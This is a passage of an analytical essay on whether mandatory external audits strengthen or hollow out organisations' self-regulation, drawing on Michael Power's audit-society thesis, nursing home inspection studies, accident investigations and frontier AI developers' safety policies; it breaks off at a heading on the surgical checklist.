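# Whether mandatory external audit changes the self-regulation it is meant to verify

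## What an audit is, what self-regulation is, and how the two meet

In an external audit, someone independent of an organisation examines it against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. The most familiar example is the yearly audit of a listed company's accounts. Public authorities have since extended audits to factory emissions, hiring software and online platforms, and the first audit requirements for the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) will take effect from 2028.

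Most of these organisations already had some supervision before the auditor came. Engineers have habits about when to recheck a test result, managers write rules, and professions expel members who disgrace them. These are all forms of self-regulation, in which people or groups control their own conduct. An audit mandate is a legal duty to submit to an outside audit. The auditor's task is often to verify self-regulation, and doing so may change it. Staff who expect an audit may check their own work more carefully, or they may check it less and spend the time on paperwork for the auditor.

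### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far the auditee meets the criteria. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2021) lists the elements of an audit as three parties (the auditee, the auditor and the readers), a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written conclusion.

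Anthropic, for example, the AI company that makes the Claude models, has published rules for itself on catastrophic risk since 2023. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, among other things. If an outside firm checked whether Anthropic kept to the policy last year, Anthropic would be the auditee and the firm would be the auditor. The readers would be customers, officials and the public. The subject matter would be the company's conduct over the twelve months, the criteria would be the text of the policy, and the evidence would be test logs, minutes and interviews. The conclusion would be a signed statement that the company did or did not comply. Anthropic already promises something close to this, a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's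 main procedural commitments, though the review does not cover outcomes.

The auditee may be one of the report's readers but, according to the IAASB, not the only one, so a confidential report that stays with management is advice rather than an audit. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A company's own code of conduct can qualify if it is specific enough to check. For example, an auditor can check whether a Risk Report came out within six months, but not whether the company kept a vague promise to be careful. A good result is only as meaningful as the criteria, since a company can comply perfectly with an undemanding policy.

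The IAASB's rules of thumb for evidence are that documents are more reliable than later recollection, direct observation is better than being told, and outside sources are better than inside ones. Evidence from inside the auditee is more reliable when the auditee's own controls work. The auditor therefore relies on the self-regulation he is examining, and needs less other evidence when it is sound. The preference for documents also gives the auditee a reason to produce them.

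Assurance is the degree of confidence that the conclusion gives its readers. Financial auditors distinguish two grades. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states an opinion that the accounts are free of material error (error large enough to change a reader's decision). With limited assurance, he does less work and states only whether he noticed anything that suggests such an error. MIA's *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), the Malaysian edition of the same framework, uses "audit" only for reasonable assurance on past accounts and calls limited assurance on them a "review". Neither grade provides certainty, because auditors test selectively and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

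In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four grades of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest grade, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the top two grades not yet feasible. Others in the field use the word "assurance" more loosely. Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, applies it to the whole process of assessing and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust, with audits, certificates and tests as tools.

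### Evaluation, inspection, certification, internal audit

Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably and so expect different things from the same exercise. The differences between the three are easiest to see at a single company.

An evaluation is a test, or set of tests, that measures what an AI model does or can do. Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system, compared the system's findings with those from bounties run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete. The tests are evaluations, and Anthropic itself judged whether the results met the goal it had set.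 An auditor would want to know whether the company ran the comparison as described, whether the bounty was a fair standard of comparison, and whether the result justified calling the goal complete.

Inspection by the state differs from audit less in technique than in power. A bank examiner serves a public authority, enters by right and reports to someone who can give orders. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, roughly the access of its own employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company likened the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. It cannot veto what METR publishes, although it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company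 itself concedes the parallel is imperfect. The chief imperfection is plain enough: METR is in the building because Anthropic invited it. (The line between the two is not sharp everywhere. ISO counts examinations by government agencies among audits.)

In certification, an outside body audits an organisation against a published standard and attests that it conforms. In 2024, Anthropic described its planned security programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001, the international standard for information security. This was the company's own description, and certification would require an outside body to attest that the programme meets the standard.

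An internal audit is carried out by an organisation on itself or commissioned for its own purposes. It is only partly independent. In ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, the examiners are not responsible for what they examine, but they still work for the same employer. Anthropic's policy provides for regular internal reviews of this sort. However well they are done, these reviews are part of self-regulation, because outsiders cannot rely on the reviewers' independence. Bogen observes, however, that insiders can examine more thoroughly because they have privileged access, while external pressure requires an impartial outsider who is free to choose the questions.

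### Three levels of self-regulation

The first level is staff norms about what a competent colleague would do when a result looks too good, or when a deadline conflicts with a safety test. People follow these norms out of conscience and because they care what their colleagues think of them. Companies sometimes rely on these norms deliberately. Anthropic, for example, commits to sharing the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and notes that staff with access could object if the public version left out too much.

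The second level is an organisation's own written rules, which management enforces with the board's backing. At Anthropic, a designated Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, staff can report breaches anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly account of those reports. The chief executive and the officer ordinarily decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. The people who enforce the rules can therefore also ask to change them, which is the usual weakness of this level.

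At the third level, a professional or industry body polices its members through fines, compulsory retraining or the loss of a licence. Accountancy has had such bodies for generations, although IAASB says that independent regulators are taking over the discipline of auditors of listed companies. AI has little at this level. Anthropic says there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for outside review of risk reports, and Brundage and colleagues are still only proposing an accreditation scheme for auditors and a body to oversee them.

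### What an audit mandate has to settle

"Mandatory audit" covers very different laws, because those who draft one must make at least five choices.

Under a mandate, the legislature decides who must be audited and when, whereas a self-regulating company decides this for itself. Anthropic, for example, has committed to a full external review if a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". It must also arrange a public or private review of all or part of a report whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of its board, asks for one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the policy, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. The company's own officers and trustees judge whether the redactions are significant.

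The legislature, a standards body, or the audited company must write the audit criteria. If the company writes them, the law in effect requires it to keep its commitments but leaves it free to commit to less. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use a company's stated policies as criteria, together with regulations and industry best practice.

Someone also has to choose and pay the auditor. Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, subject to approval by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they assess. A law could let a regulator choose the auditor, or require audited firms to pay into a common fund.

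The fourth choice is who reads the report. This varies even within Anthropic's voluntary scheme, which Infobae describes as having three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier need the company's approval before they publish, and those in the middle tier do not. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, can also publish without approval and has employee-like access. If Anthropic never approves publication of a lowest-tier evaluator's report, the company is its only reader, so the work is not an audit by the IAASB's test.

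The last choice is what follows a bad audit finding, which may be nothing, publicity, a duty to correct the fault, a fine, or a ban on releasing the product. Anthropic relies on publicity and wants reviewers' judgements to carry weight with the public and its own employees. The five choices interact, so research findings about one mandate may not hold for another. For instance, a fine gives the auditee much more reason to care who picks the auditor.

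### Four things that can happen to self-regulation

When external audit becomes mandatory, an organisation's existing self-regulation can grow stronger, stay the same, become a formality, or be replaced by external control. The table describes what an observer inside the organisation would find in each case.

| Effect | What one would observe |
|---|---|
| Strengthened | Staff find and correct more faults before the auditor arrives, including faults in areas that he does not examine. Managers act sooner on bad news. |
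| Unchanged | The same faults occur, staff catch the same share of them, and managers take the same decisions. The organisation has one more file and one more bill. |
| Hollowed out | The internal checks continue and the records improve, but the checks catch less than they used to. Effort has moved to whatever the auditor samples. |
| Replaced | The organisation drops its own checks or standards. Staff wait for the auditor's findings and work to the outside criteria. |

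The observer cannot tell these four cases apart from records alone, because the paperwork may look better in all of them. The observer needs a measure of the work that is independent of the audit file, such as how many planted faults are caught or how much harm reaches customers.

An episode at Anthropic shows why. Reviewing its first year under the policy, the company found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It also found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, so they might have understated a danger. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports both lapses and judges the risk from them minimal. Any auditor could catch the missed deadline by checking dates, but the flaw in the evaluations matters more and takes expertise to find. The company said that the three extra days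 had produced better evaluations, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Under an audit that counted days, staff might have met the deadline with worse tests, hollowing out the self-regulation while the audit file showed an improvement.

If a company's own checks were poor, replacing them with outside criteria may protect the public better. A mandate could also have different effects at different levels, making written rules firmer while engineers come to feel that safety is now the auditor's job.

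People who know auditing well expect it to have both good and bad effects. Brundage and colleagues hold that auditing complements internal safety practice, and suggest that a developer who expects independent review may invest in safeguards earlier. They also warn that audits could turn into "a checkbox exercise". The IAASB sees a similar danger inside audit firms, which are themselves inspected, because too much prescription can distract experienced staff from important judgements and undermine their motivation. Both texts offer informed expectations, not measurements of the effect.

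### Change that would have happened anyway

To measure the effect of mandatory audit on self-regulation, one has to know how self-regulation would have changed without the mandate. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, with no audit law in force. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes since the previous report, including revised thresholds for two of the main risks. Some of these changes look like tightening and some like loosening. If changes like these occurred after an audit law took effect, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute them to the law.

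The standard remedy is a comparison group. Suppose, with invented figures, that the internal checks of audited firms catch 60 of every 100 planted faults before a law and 75 after it, while those of similar firms outside the law go from 60 to 70. The effect of the law is the difference between the two changes:

(75 − 60) − (70 − 60) = 5

A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 15. The calculation holds only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. That assumption is most believable when a lottery or an arbitrary size threshold decided which firms the law covered. Firms that volunteer for audit make a poor comparison because they probably already differed from the rest.

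The remedy is hard to apply to frontier AI developers because there are few of them, a law may cover them all at once, and they can act before it takes effect. Anthropic gave METR access a month after publicly committing to stronger outside assessment, and it had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. A study that used 2028 as its starting point would place all of this in the "before" period. Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from fields with many more auditees, especially accounting.

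## The argument that audit reshapes the work it checks

The best-known argument that auditors change what they check is Michael Power's. Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made it in *The Audit Explosion* (1994), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, and expanded it into a book, *The Audit Society* (1997). Since the early 1980s, Britain and North America had added medical, technology, environmental, teaching and many other audits to the old financial kind, a trend his university credits him with spotting first. Power asked why audits had spread and how they affected the people being audited.

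### Why audit spread in Britain

The Thatcher governments of the 1980s gave public services their own managers and budgets, on the theory that hospitals and schools would run better if ministers interfered less. Ministers still had to answer for the money, and audit let them do so without interfering, since a manager could run a hospital as he liked provided that he could account for it afterwards. Power wrote in a 1994 essay that audit "saves the appearance of central control". *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) quotes the phrase in a long and hostile reading of his work.

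In financial audit, shareholders cannot watch the managers who spend their money, so they pay a third party to check the managers' accounts. Governments applied this model to public services, with taxpayers in the place of shareholders and doctors, teachers and police officers in the place of managers. According to Power, governments adopted the distrust along with the method, and once a public body had an auditor, its staff's word was no longer enough. Accountancy firms also had a commercial interest, and turned their methods into new advisory services.

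Poor results did little to slow the spread of auditing, and when an audited body failed, the usual remedy was more audit. Outsiders can rarely tell a good audit from a bad one, and many people believe that an audit promises more than it does, for instance that it will catch fraud. Power argued that this misunderstanding benefited auditors, who could charge for the higher expectation, and regulators, who appeared to be in control.

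### How work becomes auditable

Power saw auditors moving towards "systems audit", in which they examine the auditee's "own system for self-monitoring" and mostly do not inspect the daily work itself. In a hospital, for example, auditors cannot watch every operation, and few could judge the surgery if they did. Checking the hospital's own arrangements for catching mistakes is much cheaper.

External audit depends on self-monitoring that an outsider can inspect, so organisations first have to make their work auditable, in Power's phrase. A surgeon who lies awake going over a bad case is checking her own work, but an auditor cannot inspect that. The hospital therefore sets up a monthly review meeting, with a form to complete and minutes to file.

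*Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) breaks this process into two steps. Staff first turn each action into a "primary trace", a short record in a standard form, such as a tick on a checklist or an answer on a questionnaire. Someone then adds up the traces into an account of the whole organisation's performance, which others may reduce to a score or a ranking. The audit trail links the original records to the final figure, and an auditor can follow it in either direction. The standard form makes it possible to add up the traces, but whatever does not fit the form is never recorded and cannot be recovered from the totals alone.

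### Decoupling and colonisation

Power described two opposite ways this can go wrong. One is decoupling, in which staff keep the auditor's paperwork separate from the real work and carry on as before. The review meetings take place and someone files the minutes, but the surgeons still learn about their errors from one another in the corridor. The harm is limited to the cost of the paperwork and the false assurance it gives anyone who relies on it.

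In colonisation, staff adopt the audit's values in their own work. Surgeons come to judge a month by whether the forms are complete, choose cases partly for their effect on the figures, and lose interest in faults that the form does not record. Power holds that this often happens, with harmful results that nobody intended. The staff need not be cheating, and every entry in the file may be true. An investigator who compares the file with daily practice may therefore find no gap in a colonised hospital, though they would find one in a decoupled hospital.

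Researchers could distinguish decoupling from colonisation by planting faults in the work before and after an audit begins and counting how many the staff catch. Staff who keep the audit separate from their real work (decoupling) would catch as many as before. If the audit has reshaped their work (colonisation), they would catch more of the faults it counts and fewer of the rest. The same organisation can show both patterns. A school may file lesson plans that no teacher follows, while its teachers spend the spring drilling pupils for the test that decides its ranking.

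### The argument in four premises

Power wrote as a social critic and did not lay out his argument in steps. Reduced to its parts, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Members of the organisation were already checking their own work, for reasons of their own.
2. An auditor sees only what leaves a record.
3. Funders, regulators or the public reward the organisation for the record.
4. Effort is limited, so staff move it from the work to the record.

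If all four claims are true of an organisation, its own checking gets worse while its record improves. Each claim is empirical and may be true of some organisations but not others.

The argument assumes that staff were already checking their own work, that this checking caught real faults, and that they did it out of conscience, curiosity or concern for their colleagues' opinion, without needing an outsider to look. Where a profession was idle or covered up for its members, an audit has little good checking to damage. Maltby doubts that trust alone ever kept people honest. The English Exchequer was auditing in the twelfth century, and it already relied on seals, personal supervision, sampling and the division of duties. In the nineteenth century, auditors elected by ratepayers competed with government appointees and professional accountants to check the books of town corporations. Habits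 of self-checking thus grew up alongside outside checks and may have owed something to them. This is a fair objection to any general story of decline, and Power himself, in a 2003 portrait of the weary "auditee", granted that the past was far from a golden age. The objection leaves open whether a new audit displaced good habits in a particular hospital or laboratory.

Auditors can watch people work, question them, or repeat a test, so the claim that they see only records is literally false. The IAASB's rules of evidence rank direct observation above being told. But the claim comes closer to the truth when auditors lack the time, expertise or access to do more than read records. It also matters whether staff can produce the record without doing the work. Power gives the example of airline pilots, who tick off each control as they check it, so that one action serves both the flight and the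 audit trail. Pilots mostly design these checklists themselves and seldom resist additions to them. By contrast, anyone can tick a box marked "risks considered" without considering any risks.

The record draws effort away from the work only when somebody attaches more money, rank or reputation to the record than to the work itself. A restaurant with a perfect hygiene file still loses its customers if the food makes them ill that night. Patients, pupils and people who live near a factory take much longer to judge the work, so the record counts for more. The reward must also reach the people who do the checking, because a technician may not care about a grade that brings money to head office. Fear can have the same effect as reward. When the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on American companies' internal controls, the companies and their advisers documented those controls far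 beyond what the law required, which Power attributes to fear of blame.

Whether the shift of effort does harm is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *a* be the number of faults that staff catch in an hour of ordinary checking, and *r* the weekly hours that the record takes away from it. Let *b* be the number of faults that they catch in an hour of record-keeping, and *h* any extra hours of ordinary checking that management pays for. The weekly change in faults caught is then:

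*ah* + *br* − *ar*

As a made-up example, if staff catch 2 faults per hour of ordinary checking (*a* = 2) but only 0.5 per hour of record-keeping (*b* = 0.5), moving 10 hours a week from checking to records (*r* = 10) means they catch 15 fewer faults a week. If management pays for ten more hours, they catch 5 more than before. If filling in the record makes people as attentive as ordinary checking does (*b* = 2), they lose nothing even without the extra hours. The argument therefore fails for an organisation with time to spare, a proper budget for compliance, or records that are useful in themselves. Software that writes the record automatically would remove almost all the hours of record-keeping, although Power (2022), in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, sees digital technology blurring the line between accounting and surveillance. The calculation also assumes that an hour of checking is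 as effective as it was before the audit, which would be wrong if outside control weakened people's own motives.

The four premises describe staff who respond to rewards, and such staff would presumably return to their old ways if the rewards stopped. Colonisation goes further, because it requires people to come to believe in the record.

### Research assessment in British universities

Universities are the obvious place to look for colonisation, because most of the people who write about it work there. Since 1986, panels of academics have graded the research of Britain's university departments every few years, and the state has used the grades to divide up research money. Academics already had their own checks, including referees, seminars and the fear of being wrong in print. The panels read at least some of the publications, so they examine the work more directly than most auditors do.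 But they cannot see when arguing over a draft improved a paper, or when an author decided not to publish a bad one.

Publication statistics suggest that academics followed the criteria closely. Henk Moed's *UK Research Assessment Exercises* (2008) describes three episodes. The funding bodies asked for total numbers of publications for the 1992 exercise, and British scientists published substantially more articles beforehand. The funders then announced that they would assess quality instead of quantity in 1996, and authors gradually placed more papers in highly cited journals. Between 1997 and 2000, universities increased the number of staff who counted as active researchers. Colleagues put their names on one another's papers more often, but together they did not become more productive.

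A response that changes direction when the criteria change is better evidence of the assessments' influence than a single before-and-after comparison. It is still not conclusive, because co-authorship was also rising in other countries and there was no British university system without the assessments to serve as a comparison. The three episodes also don't count equally against the assessments. More co-authorship without more research looks like effort put into the record, but the move to better journals may have been what the public was paying for. A claim about self-regulation also requires evidence that academics criticised each other's drafts less carefully, which Moed's figures cannot provide.

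The evidence for the change in belief is mainly a story. The 2014 exercise added a new criterion, the impact of research outside the university, and Power illustrates its effect with a case he calls stylised "but not entirely fictional". A company's chief executive emails a researcher to say that her published work helped him change how the firm is managed. She is proud of the email but does nothing with it. Then her university has to report on impact, and her dean presses her to build a case study around the email. She thinks the idea is crude because research benefits people indirectly, for example through teaching. A newly appointed "chief impact officer" helps her write the case study, and outside assessors give it the top score. The dean, who says he shares her doubts, receives a bonus. Colleagues start asking her for advice. By the end, she is soliciting similar emails from a new class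 of research "users" and editing them to withstand inspection.

Nobody in Power's story lies, and the researcher's work may be as good as ever. She may also have learned something useful about who reads it, and a taxpayer might prefer the researcher she has become. But she has given up her own view of what research is for, and an assessor who read only the case study could not tell. The story has no weight as evidence because Power composed it to fit his theory, but it does show what someone studying the effects of audit would have to look for.

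### The case against

Much of the criticism concerns what Power counted as audit. In his 1994 essay, he treated medical, environmental and quality audits as versions of a single idea, which he declined to define. Maltby objects that this lets him include anything called an audit, and gives the example of a personal trainer's "audit" of a client's muscles. Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, also dispute his definition, along with his account of the causes and of the link between audit and performance measurement. The definition affects which evidence is relevant. For example, internal performance targets are not audits as ISO and the IAASB use the word, so evidence that targets distort work does not automatically count against audit.

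A more damaging criticism is that Power looked mainly where audit had gone wrong. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they show the outcome to be explained. A doctor who studied only patients harmed by a drug could not learn how often it did harm. Maltby reports a 2004 study of public management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues, who found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had if anything declined. They called the audit explosion a textbook case of the error. Power had left himself open to this criticism a year earlier by urging researchers to concentrate on evidence of "negative consequences". However, the eight-country finding mostly concerns how far audit had spread, and it provides little evidence about what happened inside the organisations that were audited.

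Power also said little about audits that worked. In 1997 the accountancy firm Ernst & Young disclosed lethal dangers to workers at a Nike factory in Vietnam, in an environmental audit that Maltby notes Nike itself had paid for. *Speaking softly without big sticks* (2003), an article on public-sector auditors, suggests that auditors without strong sanctions may still steer public bodies towards better financial controls of their own. In that case audit would strengthen the internal checking that Power expected it to displace. Neither example shows how often audits turn out well, but both are hard to reconcile with a theory in which audit is always either ignored or harmful.

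Maltby ends by questioning the motives of those who complain about audit. The typical victim in this literature is a senior professional who resents having to explain herself, and Maltby hears in it "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". She is probably right about some of them. But people who have an interest in escaping scrutiny can still be correct about its effects, so her remark is a reason to want better evidence than their testimony, and her own paper does not supply it.

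### Power's reply

Power conceded much of this early on. Power (2000), in *The audit society*, an essay subtitled "second thoughts", accepts that many of the book's claims need more empirical support and that the audit explosion still has to be shown to extend beyond Britain. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, takes up three weaknesses critics had raised: the British focus, the selection of cases, and the lack of a mechanism to explain why audit persists when so many people dislike its effects. He answers with the audit trail model from the 2019 article.

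The model describes how producing primary traces every day affects a person. Power supposes two opposing forces. "Push" is resentment at a crude description of one's work. "Pull" is the attraction of a number that simplifies a muddled job and seems to confirm that one does it well. Academics, for example, know the flaws in citation counts but still enjoy being cited.

In one model of how audit changes organisations, staff at first comply with a new requirement because they must. They complain openly and often decouple, keeping the records separate from how they actually work. As the record-keeping becomes routine, it takes up more of their attention. Open criticism becomes tiring and possibly bad for their careers, so the critics turn into reformers who want better measures. Eventually staff see the figures as plain facts about performance and extend the record-keeping to new areas without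 being told to. If the model is right, decoupling is often only an early phase of colonisation, the process by which audit reshapes the work itself. Researchers who study an organisation a year after a new audit law could therefore find decoupling but miss the colonisation.

Power expects the change to be faster where the traces fit existing work, where people already rate restaurants and track their health in private life, where people fear blame, and where compliance specialists have standing inside the organisation. It may stall where records are occasional and nobody powerful cares about them. His example is a diversity officer whose only output is attendance certificates from an annual half-day course.

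Power also takes a milder view of the outcome than he did in 1997. A value such as sustainability or fairness has little influence on an organisation until someone turns it into routines and figures, but doing so always puts the value at risk. Student satisfaction scores may distort teaching, but they also give universities a reason to attend to students' experience. The documentation that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was excessive, but in Power's judgement it eventually gave internal controls a visibility they had lacked.

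The model addresses the complaint about a missing mechanism by providing one that can be tested. It also partly addresses the complaint about Britain. Push and pull are not specific to one country, and Power draws on American studies of law school deans, who resented their schools' rankings and ended up paying close attention to the data behind them. It is not known how common such cases are, in America or elsewhere.

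Power has made less progress on the selection of cases. His propositions do state when the effect should be weak, so a researcher could look for organisations of that kind. But he finds a setting where all the weakening conditions hold together "difficult to imagine", and takes this difficulty as support for his thesis. That will not reassure a critic who suspected him of overlooking counter-examples. The problem of definition has probably grown worse, because the audit trail now includes hotel reviews and tagged seafood.

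Power's model is about why people keep producing records whether or not the records do any good. He takes the claim that audit does harm from earlier critics and does not show that anyone's own checking declined, so the claims about prior self-checking and limited effort have no more support than they had in 1997. He does suggest one useful measurement, the share of all work in an organisation that consists of representing, reporting and evaluating performance. Measuring that share before and after an audit mandate would show how many hours had moved to record-keeping. A separate count of faults would still be needed to show whether those hours had been doing any good in their previous use.

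## Compliance rituals and how to tell them from compliance

Hours of record-keeping are easy to count, but they include useful work as well as what critics of audit call rituals. These critics tend to use the word for any paperwork they dislike, so a researcher who wants to know whether an audit mandate produced more rituals needs a narrower definition and a way to recognise them.

### What makes an activity a ritual

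The American sociologist Robert Merton used "ritualism" to mean keeping to the approved means after giving up on the goal. He contrasted ritualists with innovators, who pursue the same goal by their own means. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007), a study of nursing home inspection in the United States, England and Australia, applied the idea to regulation. Managers of a ritualistic home do what the standards prescribe but have forgotten their purpose. An auditor who checks only for the prescribed means will pass the ritualist and fail the innovator.

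An activity is a compliance ritual if it meets three conditions. First, people actually carry it out, in a way that satisfies whoever checks. Second, it does nothing to serve the purpose of the check, so residents, patients or customers would be no worse off without it. Third, the people responsible would keep doing it even if they learned this, because they only want it to satisfy the checker.

"Purpose" here has to mean the public, protective purpose. Braithwaite and colleagues describe politicians who would rather deregulate but, because their voters want regulation, favour rules that look tough and change little. An empty form serves such a politician's private purpose very well, so if that purpose counted, hardly anything would be a ritual.

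Suppose a law requires nursing homes to write a care plan for every resident and review it each quarter, so that the people who wash, feed and lift residents know what each one needs. The table compares a compliance ritual with four kinds of conduct that people confuse with it.

| Conduct | What happens in the home | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance ritual | Nurses write and review every plan on time, then file it where the carers cannot see it. | Getting the plans to people who will use them |
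| Fraud | Nurses sign for reviews that never took place. | Catching and punishing false records |
| Creative compliance | The owner switches to a type of licence that requires no care plans, and keeps the same residents. | Redrafting the rule |
| Legal minimum | Carers follow the plans. Nurses review them once a quarter and never more often. | Nothing, unless the legislature wants more |
| Sincere compliance with a rule that does not work | Carers follow every plan faithfully, and residents fare no better. | Changing the rule |

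Creative compliance is the hardest of these to distinguish from ritual, and Braithwaite and colleagues do not always distinguish them. Their list of ritualisms includes following "the letter and not the spirit of the law". Elsewhere, though, they separate the attitudes behind the two. They describe game-players who study the rules closely to get round them and so have to think a good deal about the rules' purpose, which a ritualist has stopped doing. They also distinguish managers who capitulate, doing just enough to meet the legal minimum, from those committed to what the regulator is trying to achieve. A home that only meets the minimum still gives its residents whatever protection the legislature chose to require, so it is wrong to call minimal compliance a ritual.

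The third condition separates ritual from honest failure. A nurse who follows a useless rule in good faith will complain or try something else once she sees that it is useless.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, draw a related distinction between two kinds of decoupling. In the familiar kind, an organisation has a policy but does not follow it. In the other, it follows the policy faithfully, but doing so does not serve the policy's purpose. Suppose an AI developer's policy requires a test for dangerous capabilities before every launch. If the developer skips the test, that is the first kind. If it runs the test but would launch on the same day whatever the result, that is the second. The first kind includes fraud, and the second includes both ritual and sincere compliance with a rule that does not work.

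The first gap is easier for an auditor to find than the second. If his criteria come from the company's own policy, he can find the first by comparing the policy with the test logs. He can find the second only if his criteria let him ask whether the practice works. Bromley and Powell see organisations under growing pressure to match their practices to their policies. If auditors penalise only the first gap, organisations have a strong incentive to close it with practices that follow the policy but do not work.

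### Nursing homes and their inspectors

Braithwaite and colleagues gathered their evidence from the 1980s to the 2000s. They watched all or most of each of 157 inspections, interviewed hundreds of inspectors and took the inspectors' training courses. In Australia they surveyed the managers of 410 homes, with a response rate of 96 per cent, and inspectors completed questionnaires on 406 of those homes. The inspectors mostly worked for the state and could initiate penalties, so they had more power than an ordinary auditor.

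The care plan in the table is based on real cases. At a Chicago home, an inspector asked what use the plans were if the carers could not see them, and a nurse replied that they were there to show the state inspectors. Another American home had to add goals to its plans after a bad inspection. It chose goals that nobody could fail to meet, such as a resident keeping food out of her purse on three days out of seven.

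Homes answered criticism in the same way. American homes accepted more than 90% of findings without argument, even ones they thought wrong, as long as no penalty followed. They then submitted a plan of correction, often a new written policy, a training session, or the dismissal of someone they already meant to dismiss. The cause remained, and the fault tended to reappear at a later visit.

Some of the most striking figures in the book come from other researchers and concern fraud more than ritual. Bates-Jensen and colleagues (2003) compared charts with observed care for residents at risk of pressure sores, whom staff are supposed to turn regularly. The charts recorded a turn every two hours for 95 per cent of residents, but observers found that staff did not move 78 per cent of residents even every three hours. If both figures describe the same residents, at least 73 in every 100 had a false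 chart (95 + 78 − 100). Schnelle and colleagues (2003) studied 779 residents in 30 American homes and found that those whose records showed scheduled help with using the toilet reported no more help than the others did. Braithwaite and colleagues classify all this as ritualism. On the stricter definition, a carer who signs for a turn she did not make commits fraud, while a manager who collects the charts and never looks in the bedrooms performs a ritual. The manager's ritual can therefore rely on the carer's false records, and punishing the carer does not change the manager's habits.

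Inspectors had rituals too. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards for American homes, and most states had added roughly as many of their own, far more than a team could check in one visit. One Chicago team found the food in a home so bad that it could not investigate properly in the time allowed, so it rated every dietary standard "met". A dietician the team sent two weeks later rated many of them "not met". In a New York trial of a new inspection method, inspectors were supposed to judge the treatment of pressure sores from the patient's chart. One inspector watched the treatment instead and found that the sore was getting worse. The evaluators recorded this as an error because she had done more than the protocol required.

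Australia had 31 broad standards at the time. Its inspectors discussed the evidence on each standard as a team before rating it, and had to give the home their reasons. When two inspectors rated the same home independently, their total scores agreed almost perfectly (0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is complete agreement). American ratings were much less consistent. Braithwaite and colleagues conclude that long lists of precise rules produce ritual and unreliable ratings, while a few broad principles leave inspectors free to follow up what they notice. They admit that the studies were small and all had design flaws, and that the difference between the countries may not be real. The countries also differed in many ways besides the number of standards.

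The book establishes that rituals occur in homes and among inspectors and shows in detail how they work, but it does not measure how common they are. The study had no uninspected homes for comparison, so it cannot show how much ritual the inspections caused, or whether the worst homes would have been even worse without inspection. Some of the evidence points to real benefits. Australian homes whose inspectors had offered informal praise improved more over the next two years, which is hard to explain if the managers were complying only for show.

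### Audits that came before accidents

The Australian survey covered both good and bad homes, whereas *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examines 44 reports on major accidents. It collects what investigators wrote about safety audits that could have helped but did not. These statements show what investigators think an audit is for. They are typically counterfactuals, for instance that auditors would have found the corroded pipe if they had looked at pipes as well as procedures.

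The analysis identified nine failures in four groups. In the first, auditors saw a threat but misjudged how much it mattered. In the second, a known problem was getting worse and the audit did not lead anyone to act in time. The third involved confusion about the audit's purpose and scope. In the last, auditors concentrated on paperwork at the expense of operations, paid too little attention to the critical hazards, or "failed silently", missing the threat and praising the site's performance.

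Only some of these are rituals. An auditor who examines a real hazard and underrates it has made a mistake that better training might prevent. The paperwork audit comes closest to the definition, if those who commissioned it would have been content with it anyway. Silent failure may be the most dangerous of the nine, whatever its cause, because managers who have just received a good report are less likely to look for problems. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for the general problem of a safety activity giving people assurance that nothing in it justifies.

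The 44 reports cannot show how often audits fail, because the sample, like Power's, consists of cases that went wrong. Auditors may have spent as much time on paperwork at sites that had no accident, in which case paperwork would not distinguish dangerous sites from safe ones. Investigators also write with hindsight, when the warning that mattered is easy to pick out from the hundreds that did not. The study is a good catalogue of the ways an audit can miss a danger, but it was not designed to measure how often they occur.

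Hutchinson is also not a neutral observer. He told the podcast The Safety of Work that he had become disillusioned with having to do so much safety work when it was not helping.

### The surgical checklist

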